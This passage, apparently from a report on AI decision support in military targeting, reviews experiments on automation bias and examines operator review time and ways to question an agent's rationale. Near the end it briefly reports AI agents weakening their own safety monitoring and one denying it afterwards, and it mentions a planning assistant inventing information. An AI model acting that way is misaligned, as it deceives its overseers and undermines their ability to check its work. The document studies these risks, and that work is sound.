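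Time (2026) reports similar findings about when people should use AI. Participants who had enough time did worse if they used it early, partly because they anchored on the model's first framing of the problem. Those who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

Committing first could slow the warehouse officer down, but it could also help her notice that the agent's rationale is incomplete. Suppose she reads the three reports alone and decides to keep watching the building. The agent then recommends a strike and cites the same three reports. She now has a reason to ask what else it used, which was the database entry. If she had read the rationale first, the reports might have seemed sufficient.

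Committing to a view first doesn't fully protect an officer from being swayed. In the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's leaning raised by 53 percentage points the rate at which analysts abandoned a side they had already taken. If the officer's first view matches the agent's, she may also trust the agent more for agreeing with her, as participants in the triage study did.

Another approach is to show users the evidence for and against each option and let them choose, without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "evaluative AI" and contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" design. Evaluative AI should make users less likely to fixate on one answer, but it takes more effort to use, so it may suit a planning cell better than an officer with dozens of cases to clear.

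*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) tested a related design in which people saw an argument from a second model that disagreed with the first. In a pilot study, this reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. A headquarters could have a second agent argue against every proposed strike. That agent would probably question only the three reports unless it had access to the first agent's log, which would give it a reason to question the age of the site record. It would also have to argue against good strikes, and officers who hear a fluent objection every time may learn to ignore it.

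Simple warnings are easier to add. Bo and colleagues (2025), whose results Marusich and colleagues summarise, found that a disclaimer that stays on the screen tends to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Other interventions they tested could reduce overreliance but also slowed decisions.

### How far the findings apply to military operators

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to military use than their size. Rates such as 73.2 per cent depend on the puzzles, the model and the people, and a targeting cell would have its own rates. Comparisons of the same task with and without an explanation are a better guide, because these factors affect both conditions.

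Officers might resist weak explanations when the stakes are high, as people at Langer's photocopier seem to have done when the request was large. Officers also answer for their decisions and often work in teams, where a colleague may object. The participants in the Army laboratory's experiment were paid five dollars and had little reason to investigate further.

Other differences could make officers more vulnerable. Participants in that laboratory experiment learned after every decision whether the model had been right, which officers rarely do, and still gained nothing from its explanations. The model was also wrong in roughly three cases out of ten, often enough for people to stay alert. An agent that was wrong once in fifty cases would give officers far less practice at doubting it. Expertise does not seem to offer much protection either, since MIT Solve's experts reacted like everyone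 else and the professional analysts mostly followed a coin flip.

It is also unclear which military recommendations an explanation would make most persuasive. In the MIT Solve study, reasons were especially effective when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Okoone reports that the researchers link this to people's tendency to give negative information more weight, and to rejection being easier to justify under uncertainty. By that logic, a rationale for holding fire might influence an officer more than a rationale for striking. But in a unit under attack, striking may seem easier to justify.

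GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which wrote these explanations, are now old. Marusich and colleagues compared the explanations with ones they generated using newer models, and do not expect very different results. Smith and colleagues want researchers to repeat their work in military exercises or emergency medicine drills, where time is short and resources are scarce.

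## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The few experiments with military and intelligence personnel have not found that they approve whatever a machine recommends, as scholars of military AI often fear. Some found signs of the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or preferring a human's equally good advice. But almost none of these experiments gave participants a written rationale. In several civilian experiments, people followed an AI adviser more readily when it gave reasons, even when it was wrong, and scholars often expect the same of soldiers.

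### Strike approvals on a replica targeting system

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI tool or human analysts.

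According to the summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when relying on a human intelligence officer than when relying on the system. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information eliminated the difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

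The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), refers to this information as "explainable AI" features. A reader commented below that post that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, the feature was closer to the citations in the warehouse rationale than to its argument. Source data can help an officer understand the situation at the target, but they may not include whatever determined the system's recommendation.

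The abstract also credits these features with promoting "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice. Approval rates can't establish that unless the researchers know which strikes participants should have refused, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any recommendation known to be wrong. Suppose 50 people in 100 approve a strike when an officer recommends it and 40 when the system does, and that adding source data raises the second figure to 50, closing the gap. The ten additional approvals are right if the building holds rockets and wrong if it belongs to a freight company, but the approval rates are the same in both cases. A gap can also close because people become warier of the human officer.

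The finding on automation bias is limited in a similar way, because participants who did not favour the machine over the human may still have approved too many strikes whichever one advised them. Preferring the human is also not necessarily a mistake. An officer can question an analyst and hold him responsible, and she may have good reason to think him more accurate. Her preference is algorithm aversion only if the machine's advice is equally good.

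Factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence also affected approval. According to the same reader's comment, participants approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or were politically conservative. Another reader wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, since disputed press accounts describe very fast approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

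### Aircraft identification at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used a task with right answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five showed enough to work out the answer, but in the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

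After each answer, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. It came with a line stating that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

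The main results cover the easier pictures on which the advice came from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the raw ones because they have a different denominator. The raw figure for cadets, 3.9 per cent, is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted figure, 8.3 per cent, is a share of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in half of the 516 rounds, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of 796, or 18.0 per cent. The small remaining differences come from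 the statistical model, which used 870 rounds and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and people's knowledge of AI and beliefs about it. The higher figures are more relevant to a commander who wants to know how often her staff would accept a bad recommendation.

Halving the denominator for right advice gives a much stranger result, with cadets rejecting it in 229 of 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. The likely reason is how Kahn and colleagues counted rejections. They define following advice as switching to it, and write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets saw five easier pictures each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The reported 516 is so close to this that it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet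 who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected right advice.

A cadet might receive correct advice from an AI in 100 rounds, having already answered correctly in 80 of them. If she accepts the AI's correction in 10 of the other 20, she has rejected half of the corrections she needed. Counting every round in which she kept her answer as a rejection would put her rejection rate at 90 per cent, because the count would include the 80 rounds in which she had nothing to change.

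The study's finding that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore weak. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The counts for wrong advice are flawed too, because a participant who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would count as having correctly rejected the advice. Correcting this would probably widen the gap between the groups, since the public seem to have made more mistakes of their own.

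That difference in skill is also the main reason the gap is hard to interpret. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, where chance would have given 50. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five pictures, which give a rough measure of skill.

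The groups differed in other ways. The public took part three years earlier, before chatbots were in everyday use, and 43 per cent of them were male, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. The cadets were the 45 per cent of those invited who volunteered, and they received a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. But participants' scores for AI knowledge, familiarity and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI made the difference.

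Cadets paid attention to the line about testing. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6 per cent when it wasn't, while it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The public responded to neither description. (The paper's summary statistics put the cadets' overall switching rate at 14 per cent, about double these figures, so the comparison is safer to rely on than the levels.)

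Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, and in a real headquarters it would be sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system. In the experiment, however, the researchers set the well-tested adviser's accuracy at random, so it was right no more often than the other. The cadets were responding to a label that gave them no information about the picture in front of them. The warehouse agent could truthfully carry a label like this, and the officer would not learn from it that the record was stale.

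### Soldiers who trusted their own eyes

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in control of a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and had to decide whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some strangers carried a gun and others a camera or a phone. Some clips showed labels like those of object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong.

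Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on participants' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they could see for themselves, partly because the researchers had told them at the start that the labels might be wrong. The study had 81 participants, so its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The trainees often made wrong decisions when they ignored the labels. In one set of clips they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, about 93 per cent of decisions in the sharper footage were right with the rifle but only 29 per cent with the camera, meaning that the trainees usually shot a person who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes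 if the trainees had paid attention to them, but ignoring the labels also protected the trainees from the incorrect ones.

The warning about errors may have been too general. An officer who knows only that labels are sometimes wrong can't tell which ones to doubt, so she may disregard them all. If she knew that the software often mistakes cameras for rifles in poor light but rarely does in daylight, she could use some labels and question others.

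### Imagery analysts and a table of statistics

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) tested what he calls explainable recommendations on imagery analysts. The analysts counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite pictures with help from an AI. One group saw a single number from the AI. The other saw six estimates and a table of statistics for six models, and had to pick the best model by finding the lowest scores on two measures of how well a model fits its data. In the sample display, the estimates ranged from 4 cars to 26.

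Of the 75 analysts who started, 47 finished. Those with the table averaged 3.94 errors, compared with 6.06 for those with the single number. In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the US agency that handles satellite imagery looked for mistakes in a text. People with the table again made fewer errors, 3.30 compared with 3.90.

These results are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because the table had nothing real to explain. Hood invented the AI's output and scattered its recommendations at random around the right answer, so an analyst could not have learned from the table when the AI was wrong. People with the table also kept about as close to the AI's recommendations as the others did. Their advantage therefore probably came from counting better themselves. Perhaps six conflicting estimates made them look at the picture again, although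 Hood did not find that the table made people more engaged in the task.

Participants in the experiments also judged their own reliance poorly. Those who saw a single number reported relying on the AI more than those who saw the table, but their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's. The difference in reported reliance was borderline in the first experiment (p = 0.06) and clear in the second. Hood let half of the participants in the second experiment choose a format, and 68 per cent of them chose the single number, which was associated with more errors. Having a choice improved accuracy whichever format people picked.

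### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems. Each officer read nine descriptions of a system that the Army uses in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, precision, independence and regulator, and the number of civilian deaths.

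On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the most civilians died. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, but whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no difference.

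The experiment measured the officers' attitudes but not their behaviour, since nobody had to follow or reject a recommendation. The officer who will never fully trust AI might still approve its proposals when tired in the middle of the night. The descriptions also included facts that an operator would learn only after the decision, such as the number of civilians killed. The nine features did not include whether the system could explain itself, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would raise these officers' trust or whether they should.

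### A language-model planning assistant

Only one of these studies used explanations generated by a language model, and none of its participants were soldiers. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected an assistant to a military simulator. They work for CAE, which makes such simulators, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants protected a secure site, responding to intruders, attacks and false alarms by sending out units such as a drone, a patrol boat or a guard. The assistant suggested the next step, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian, and explained its reasoning if asked.

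One model wrote an overall plan that participants never saw, a second turned this plan into next steps as events unfolded, and a third answered questions. The model that explained a suggestion was therefore not the one that had made it. It had the other two models' output, but an explanation from a different model is no more certain to report what produced a suggestion than one the same model writes afterwards.

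Price and colleagues judged the suggestions credible, but the assistant did not measurably improve how participants dealt with threats or how quickly they responded. Participants engaged with it relatively little and found it distracting. It also worsened their ratings of workload, usability and trust, especially in the busier sessions, which had 14 threats instead of five. The assistant sometimes gave made-up information or failed to follow the rules in its instructions.

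All ten participants were CAE employees, and none reported any military experience. With so few people, the trial could have detected only large effects. It compared sessions with and without the assistant, but did not compare suggestions with and without reasons, or right suggestions with wrong ones. The low engagement still matters for explanations, because reasons that appear only on request don't help an operator who is too busy to ask.

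### What the studies establish together

| Study | Participants | What the AI provided | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Target intelligence, with more detail in some cases | Approval of strikes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | An identification and a line about testing | Switching to right and wrong advice |
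| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Labels on video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Hood | 75 imagery analysts and 124 other agency staff | A number or a table of statistics | Counting errors and closeness to the AI's figure |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Nothing (imaginary systems) | Stated trust |
| Price and colleagues | 10 civilians | Suggestions from a language model, with reasons on request | Handling of threats, attention and opinions |

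None of these studies found that military personnel defer to machines more than to people, or more than civilians do. This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer recommends, but it doesn't show that they are immune to automation bias. When the AI was wrong, the cadets still followed it about one time in twelve, on pictures they could check for themselves, and that rate would be alarming in decisions about strikes.

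The evidence for algorithm aversion is also mixed. The Israeli personnel preferred advice from a human, but the published summaries don't show that the machine's advice was equally good. The West Point figures for rejecting correct advice probably include people who had no need to change their answer. The Australian trainees come closest to a clear case, since they seem to have disregarded correct labels while making serious mistakes, but the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

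Whether people can look for themselves may matter more than whether they are soldiers. The trainees watched the stranger on video and the cadets had the aircraft in front of them, so both could compare the machine's advice with what they saw. The warehouse officer can't see inside the building, so her wariness would have to come from her knowledge of the agent or from doubts about the evidence it cites.

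Automation bias and algorithm aversion can also occur together. An operator who accepted recommendations by tossing a coin would follow half of the wrong ones and reject half of the right ones. Kahn and colleagues instead reason that strong automation bias rules out strong algorithm aversion, which would be true if people differed only in how much advice they accept.

Even with hindsight, people disagree about whether the crew of the *Vincennes* trusted the Aegis system too little or too much. Kahn and colleagues use the disaster to illustrate algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. Wood quotes a description of the same crew as overconfident in the system. A navy would train crews to rely on Aegis more if it accepted the first account, and to question it if it accepted the second.

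No experiment here combined military participants, rationales written by a language model, and recommendations that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The evidence that a fluent rationale makes people accept bad advice therefore still comes from civilians. The Israeli result is a reason to doubt that soldiers' wariness would protect them, because a little more information was enough to remove the preference for a human's word. If a rationale reduces wariness equally for sound and unsound recommendations, soldiers will accept more bad recommendations as well as more good ones. Researchers could test this with the replica system by planting stale records behind some of the proposed strikes, adding a generated rationale for half of the participants, and comparing how often each group approves the good strikes and the bad ones.

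## How much time operators have to examine a rationale

Even a wary officer can't question a record she has no time to look up. The time available ranges from days for a bridge on a planned target list to seconds for an incoming missile, and how a rationale can help an operator depends on how much time she has.

### Days, minutes and seconds

In planned targeting, which American doctrine calls deliberate, staff choose fixed objects such as depots and headquarters well before the attack. The usual American cycle for planning air strikes takes about three days. In that time an officer can read every cited report, ask how old the site records are, have a drone watch the building and consult a lawyer. The warehouse belongs in this category unless the rockets are about to leave. The main risk is that the facts change between approval and attack, so someone has to check again shortly before the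 strike.

Fleeting targets allow much less time. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher will drive off in ten minutes. If a missile needs four minutes to reach it, and clearing the airspace and estimating civilian harm take another three, the officer has three minutes to examine the rationale. She can read a 300-word rationale and most of one report, so she has to know which report matters most.

Defence against incoming fire leaves operators almost no time to read a rationale. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 24 km away will arrive in 80 seconds, and the crew must fire well before that. The most important judgment comes earlier, when a commander decides where to switch the system to automatic and which speeds and headings it should treat as hostile.

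Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, apply this reasoning to AI in warfare generally. They argue that by the time an AI prompts someone to approve or veto a specific strike, it is far too late for human control. This is convincing for missile defence but too pessimistic for the warehouse, where an officer with an afternoon to check could still find out who rents the building.

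### The arithmetic of one warehouse

The warehouse rationale takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If each of the three cited reports takes two minutes, checking the recommendation takes 7.25 minutes, so one officer can check about eight an hour if she never pauses. Checking fifty an hour would require 362.5 minutes of reading, slightly more than six people can do in an hour, so the headquarters would need seven.

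Seven officers are enough only if the recommendations arrive at a steady rate. If all 50 arrive together, the last officer will finish after 58 minutes, long after the launcher has left.

In 20 seconds the officer can read 80 words, roughly the first quarter of the rationale, and she can't open any of the reports.

She would not find the outdated database entry in the full 7.25 minutes either. With a list of retrieved records sorted by age, she might spot it in half a minute, but checking whether it was still correct could then take an hour of phone calls. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

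### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system that had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to Longreads' summary of his article, *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one source said that staff would personally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone.

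UPI (2024) quotes an officer who told *The Guardian* that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and do dozens of them. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a later article in +972 Magazine, which also published Abraham's report, attributes the practice to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The accounts are anonymous and so similar that they may come from one person, in which case they count as one report.

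The Israeli military rejects this picture. Its statement (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. According to the statement, a listing can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. Under the process it describes, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar argument by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room".

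These accounts are partly compatible, since the military's statement sets out rules and Abraham's source described practice early in the war. An analyst might have spent 20 seconds on a name and passed it to people who spent an hour on it. But the source spoke of authorising a bombing, which is not the analyst's job under the official procedure. Either one of the accounts is wrong on that point or staff were not following the procedure. The military's statement gives no review times. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reported claims without access to the Israeli military. Time-stamped logs of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute.

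Lavender also differs from the warehouse agent in that it gave each person a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. The Gaza reports are therefore evidence about hurried approval, not about how people read a written rationale.

### The tempo of the war with Iran

Admiral Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that he also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both statements can be true, but neither includes how long a human spent on a decision.

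The publicly available figures from the war are counts of targets, such as the roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, for the claim that Maven has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. A European general quoted in The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* described going from ten targets a day to 300, and hoping to reach 3,000.

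The next table shows how much operators would have to read, given these figures, if every target came with a rationale and three reports like those for the warehouse.

| Targets a day | Hours of reading | Officers on duty around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 300 | 36 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 121 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 363 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 604 | 26 |

Reading the rationales for even 5,000 targets a day would take only 78 people across three shifts, a small number for a system with over 100,000 users. If operators approve targets in 20 seconds, the amount of text does not explain their speed. Checking the same number of targets independently, at two hours each, would take about 1,250 people across three shifts, all of whom would also need access to drones, archives or local contacts.

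Staff can approve targets long before a strike, so a high rate of strikes doesn't prove that anyone approved them at that rate. The Economist reports that Israeli planners had a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian targets before the war. Staff could have reviewed those targets over months, but they would have had much less time to review any that software generated during the first day. The public figures don't show how many of the targets struck came from each group.

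### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from at least 157 to at least 175, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Common Dreams, Democratic lawmakers asked the defense secretary whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

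No public finding attributes the strike to an AI error. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that later reporting points to outdated intelligence, not AI itself, as the likely cause. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that warnings about outdated intelligence were reportedly available but bypassed, and that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its inquiry by mid-2026. If the warnings were bypassed, more reading time alone would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on them.

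### Testimony to Congress

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). They were probably speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that has no power to write laws. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes, but nobody from the Pentagon.

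In May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to extend it to over three million users. Most of those users will never approve a strike, but the number of recommendations can grow far faster than the number of officers qualified to reject them.

The witnesses warn about what could happen, but without figures on review times, nobody outside the military can tell how often it already does. In Marijan's more precise description, judgment may become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". For example, an officer could complete the procedure by clicking "approve" after 20 seconds, with little time to examine the rationale.

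### Experiments with a clock

Laboratory studies give some idea of what time pressure does. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, a 30-second timer lowered the rate at which people corrected a faulty chatbot by 12 percentage points. In another, small payments and immediate feedback raised that rate by 19 points. A targeting officer on a busy shift works under time pressure, usually without immediate feedback.

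The psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had people look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. Some worked alone and others got advice from an automated aid. The shorter limit worsened the decisions of people who worked alone and of those who saw the advice before inspecting the image. It did not measurably worsen the decisions of people who got the advice after their own inspection. But people working with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

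The result is another reason to have officers look at the evidence before the recommendation. In the warehouse case, this would add no reading time, since the three reports and the rationale take 7.25 minutes in either order. It would be less practical in the launcher case, because an officer with three minutes would run out of time before reaching the recommendation.

Having many tasks can also put operators under pressure. In the small British trial, the planning assistant seemed most burdensome in the busier sessions.

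None of these experiments used anything like a targeting file. A unit could run one that does by giving officers 20 seconds, 75 seconds or 7.25 minutes to review the same mixture of sound and faulty targeting recommendations, then comparing how many faulty ones they accept. If the rationales omit the record that should decide the case, extra time may help very little and could even make officers more confident in a bad recommendation.

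### What the saved time is for

Delay can also kill people. If the rockets in a warehouse will hit a town tonight, an officer who spends a day on inquiries will be too late to stop them. Slow processing can also leave intelligence out of date before anyone acts on it. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, supports AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

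Much of the time saved had gone to routine work, such as copying coordinates between screens, rather than to judgment. In a video described by ABC17 News, Stanley said Maven brought together work that had been spread across eight or nine systems. The NZ Herald reports that a former Israeli military leader said image recognition had cut a week's search of satellite footage to 30 minutes. Officers could spend the hours saved on hard cases.

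How much time operators have to examine a rationale depends on how many targets their commanders want. A hypothetical cell with 80 hours of staff time a day spends eight hours preparing each of ten targets. Software then cuts the preparation to 15 minutes per target. If the cell still handles ten targets a day, it has more than seven and a half hours left to examine each one. If it handles 300, as in the European general's example, it has one minute for each.

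There is some evidence that the second outcome is more likely in a long war. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces work through their prepared list and start "demanding targets". In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said that commanders in the Iran campaign faced greater pressure to create targets more quickly. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the general's figures.

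David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. That distinction is hard to maintain when an officer has one minute per target, because the officer remains in charge but has time only to agree.

### Ways to protect scrutiny

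A headquarters that can't examine every recommendation fully could rank them by how much scrutiny they need. If 50 arrive each hour and two officers are available, the officers have 120 minutes between them. They could spend the full 7.25 minutes on each of ten cases and about 70 seconds on each of the other 40.

The benefit depends on how accurate the ranking is. Suppose five of the 50 are wrong, a full check catches 80 per cent of errors, and a quick look catches 10 per cent. If the ranking puts four of the five in the top group, the officers would catch 3.3 errors on average. If the ranking is no better than chance, they would catch 1.2. Seven officers who fully checked everything would catch four.

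Ranking cases by the agent's stated confidence would work poorly, because the warehouse recommendation, at 85 per cent, might get only a quick look. Software could instead rank cases by the age of the oldest record, the number of people living nearby and whether the strike can wait. An operator with three minutes to review a strike on a launcher should not have to spend any of that time on a planned strike that can wait until morning.

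Shorter, structured rationales would also help. The warehouse case might fit into these lines:

- Recommendation: strike.
- Depends on: site record, last updated 17 months ago.
- Also supports: lorries at night, one local source, radio traffic somewhere in the district.
- If the site record is wrong: keep watching.
- Not checked: current tenant.

An officer could read this in about ten seconds and learn more about the recommendation than she would from the 300 words. Software would have to fill in the second and fourth lines from the results of rerunning the agent without each record in turn, because the model's own account of its reasons may be as incomplete as the original rationale. These reruns can be done overnight for planned targets but may be too slow for fleeting ones.

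Another remedy is a legal minimum for review time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system kills, with an exception for time-critical defence. This might stop an accidental click or give an operator time to abort, but she could not examine a rationale in the time it takes to read 20 words. The group's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the armed services committees, asks Congress to require enough time and information for genuine judgment, which is closer to what the warehouse officer lacks.

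A longer minimum review time, say seven minutes for a planned strike, is easier to justify as a limit on the number of strikes than as a way to improve each decision. A commander who wanted 50 approvals an hour would need seven officers or have to accept fewer strikes. But the minimum would not guarantee that officers used the time well. An officer could work on something else while the clock ran, and in the Army laboratory's experiment, people who took longer over highly persuasive explanations did not decide better. Marijan adds that operators need the authority to question a recommendation, since extra time does little for an officer whose commander won't accept a refusal.

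Adding reviewers helps most when they check different things. If two officers each miss 40 per cent of errors independently, only 16 per cent of errors will get past both. But if they read the same rationale and overlook the same omission, the second may add nothing, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. For the warehouse, it would be better for one officer to read the rationale and its reports while another, who hasn't seen the recommendation, checks the retrieved records and their dates.

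## Questioning the agent before acting

An officer can also question the agent itself. If she types "Why this warehouse?", she gets a reply within seconds, and it may read as if it came from a colleague who remembers making the decision.

### What happens when an operator asks "why?"

The harness adds her question to the end of the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model, which writes a reply the same way it wrote the rationale. The model has no stored account of why it recommended the strike. If the database entry is still in its context, the reply may mention it. But the context also contains the recommendation and 300 words supporting it, so the reply will probably repeat the same case. If the reply agrees with the rationale, that is therefore only weak confirmation.

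Unlike the model's reply, the harness's log is a record, so it would contain the 17-month-old entry whatever the model writes later. But it would not show whether the entry affected the recommendation.

A saved chain of thought falls somewhere between the two, because the model wrote it but did so before making the recommendation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a planted hint influenced a model's answer. When the answer did not mention the hint, the reasoning text still referred to it 82 per cent of the time.

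The log is a better source than the agent's own answers for finding out what the agent did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then denied doing so.

### Which replies an operator can check

Four questions cover most of what the officer might ask.

| Question | What the reply amounts to | How to check it without the agent's word |
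|---|---|---|
| Why this warehouse? | A claim about which evidence mattered | Remove that evidence and run the agent again |
| Why not keep watching it? | A claim about what ruled out the alternative | Change that obstacle and run the agent again |
| What would change your answer? | A prediction | Make the change and run the agent again |
| What did you leave out? | A list of unmentioned material | Compare the list with the log |

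Replies to the first two questions usually mix claims about the world with claims about the agent. If the agent replies that it advised against waiting because the rockets might move tonight, the officer can look for a report of an imminent move. Such a report would support the strike, but it would not establish that the possible move was the agent's reason for its advice. The agent may not have compared a strike with surveillance until she asked.

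"What would change your answer?" is the most useful of the four, because a specific reply gives her something to test.

### Asking whether something influenced the answer

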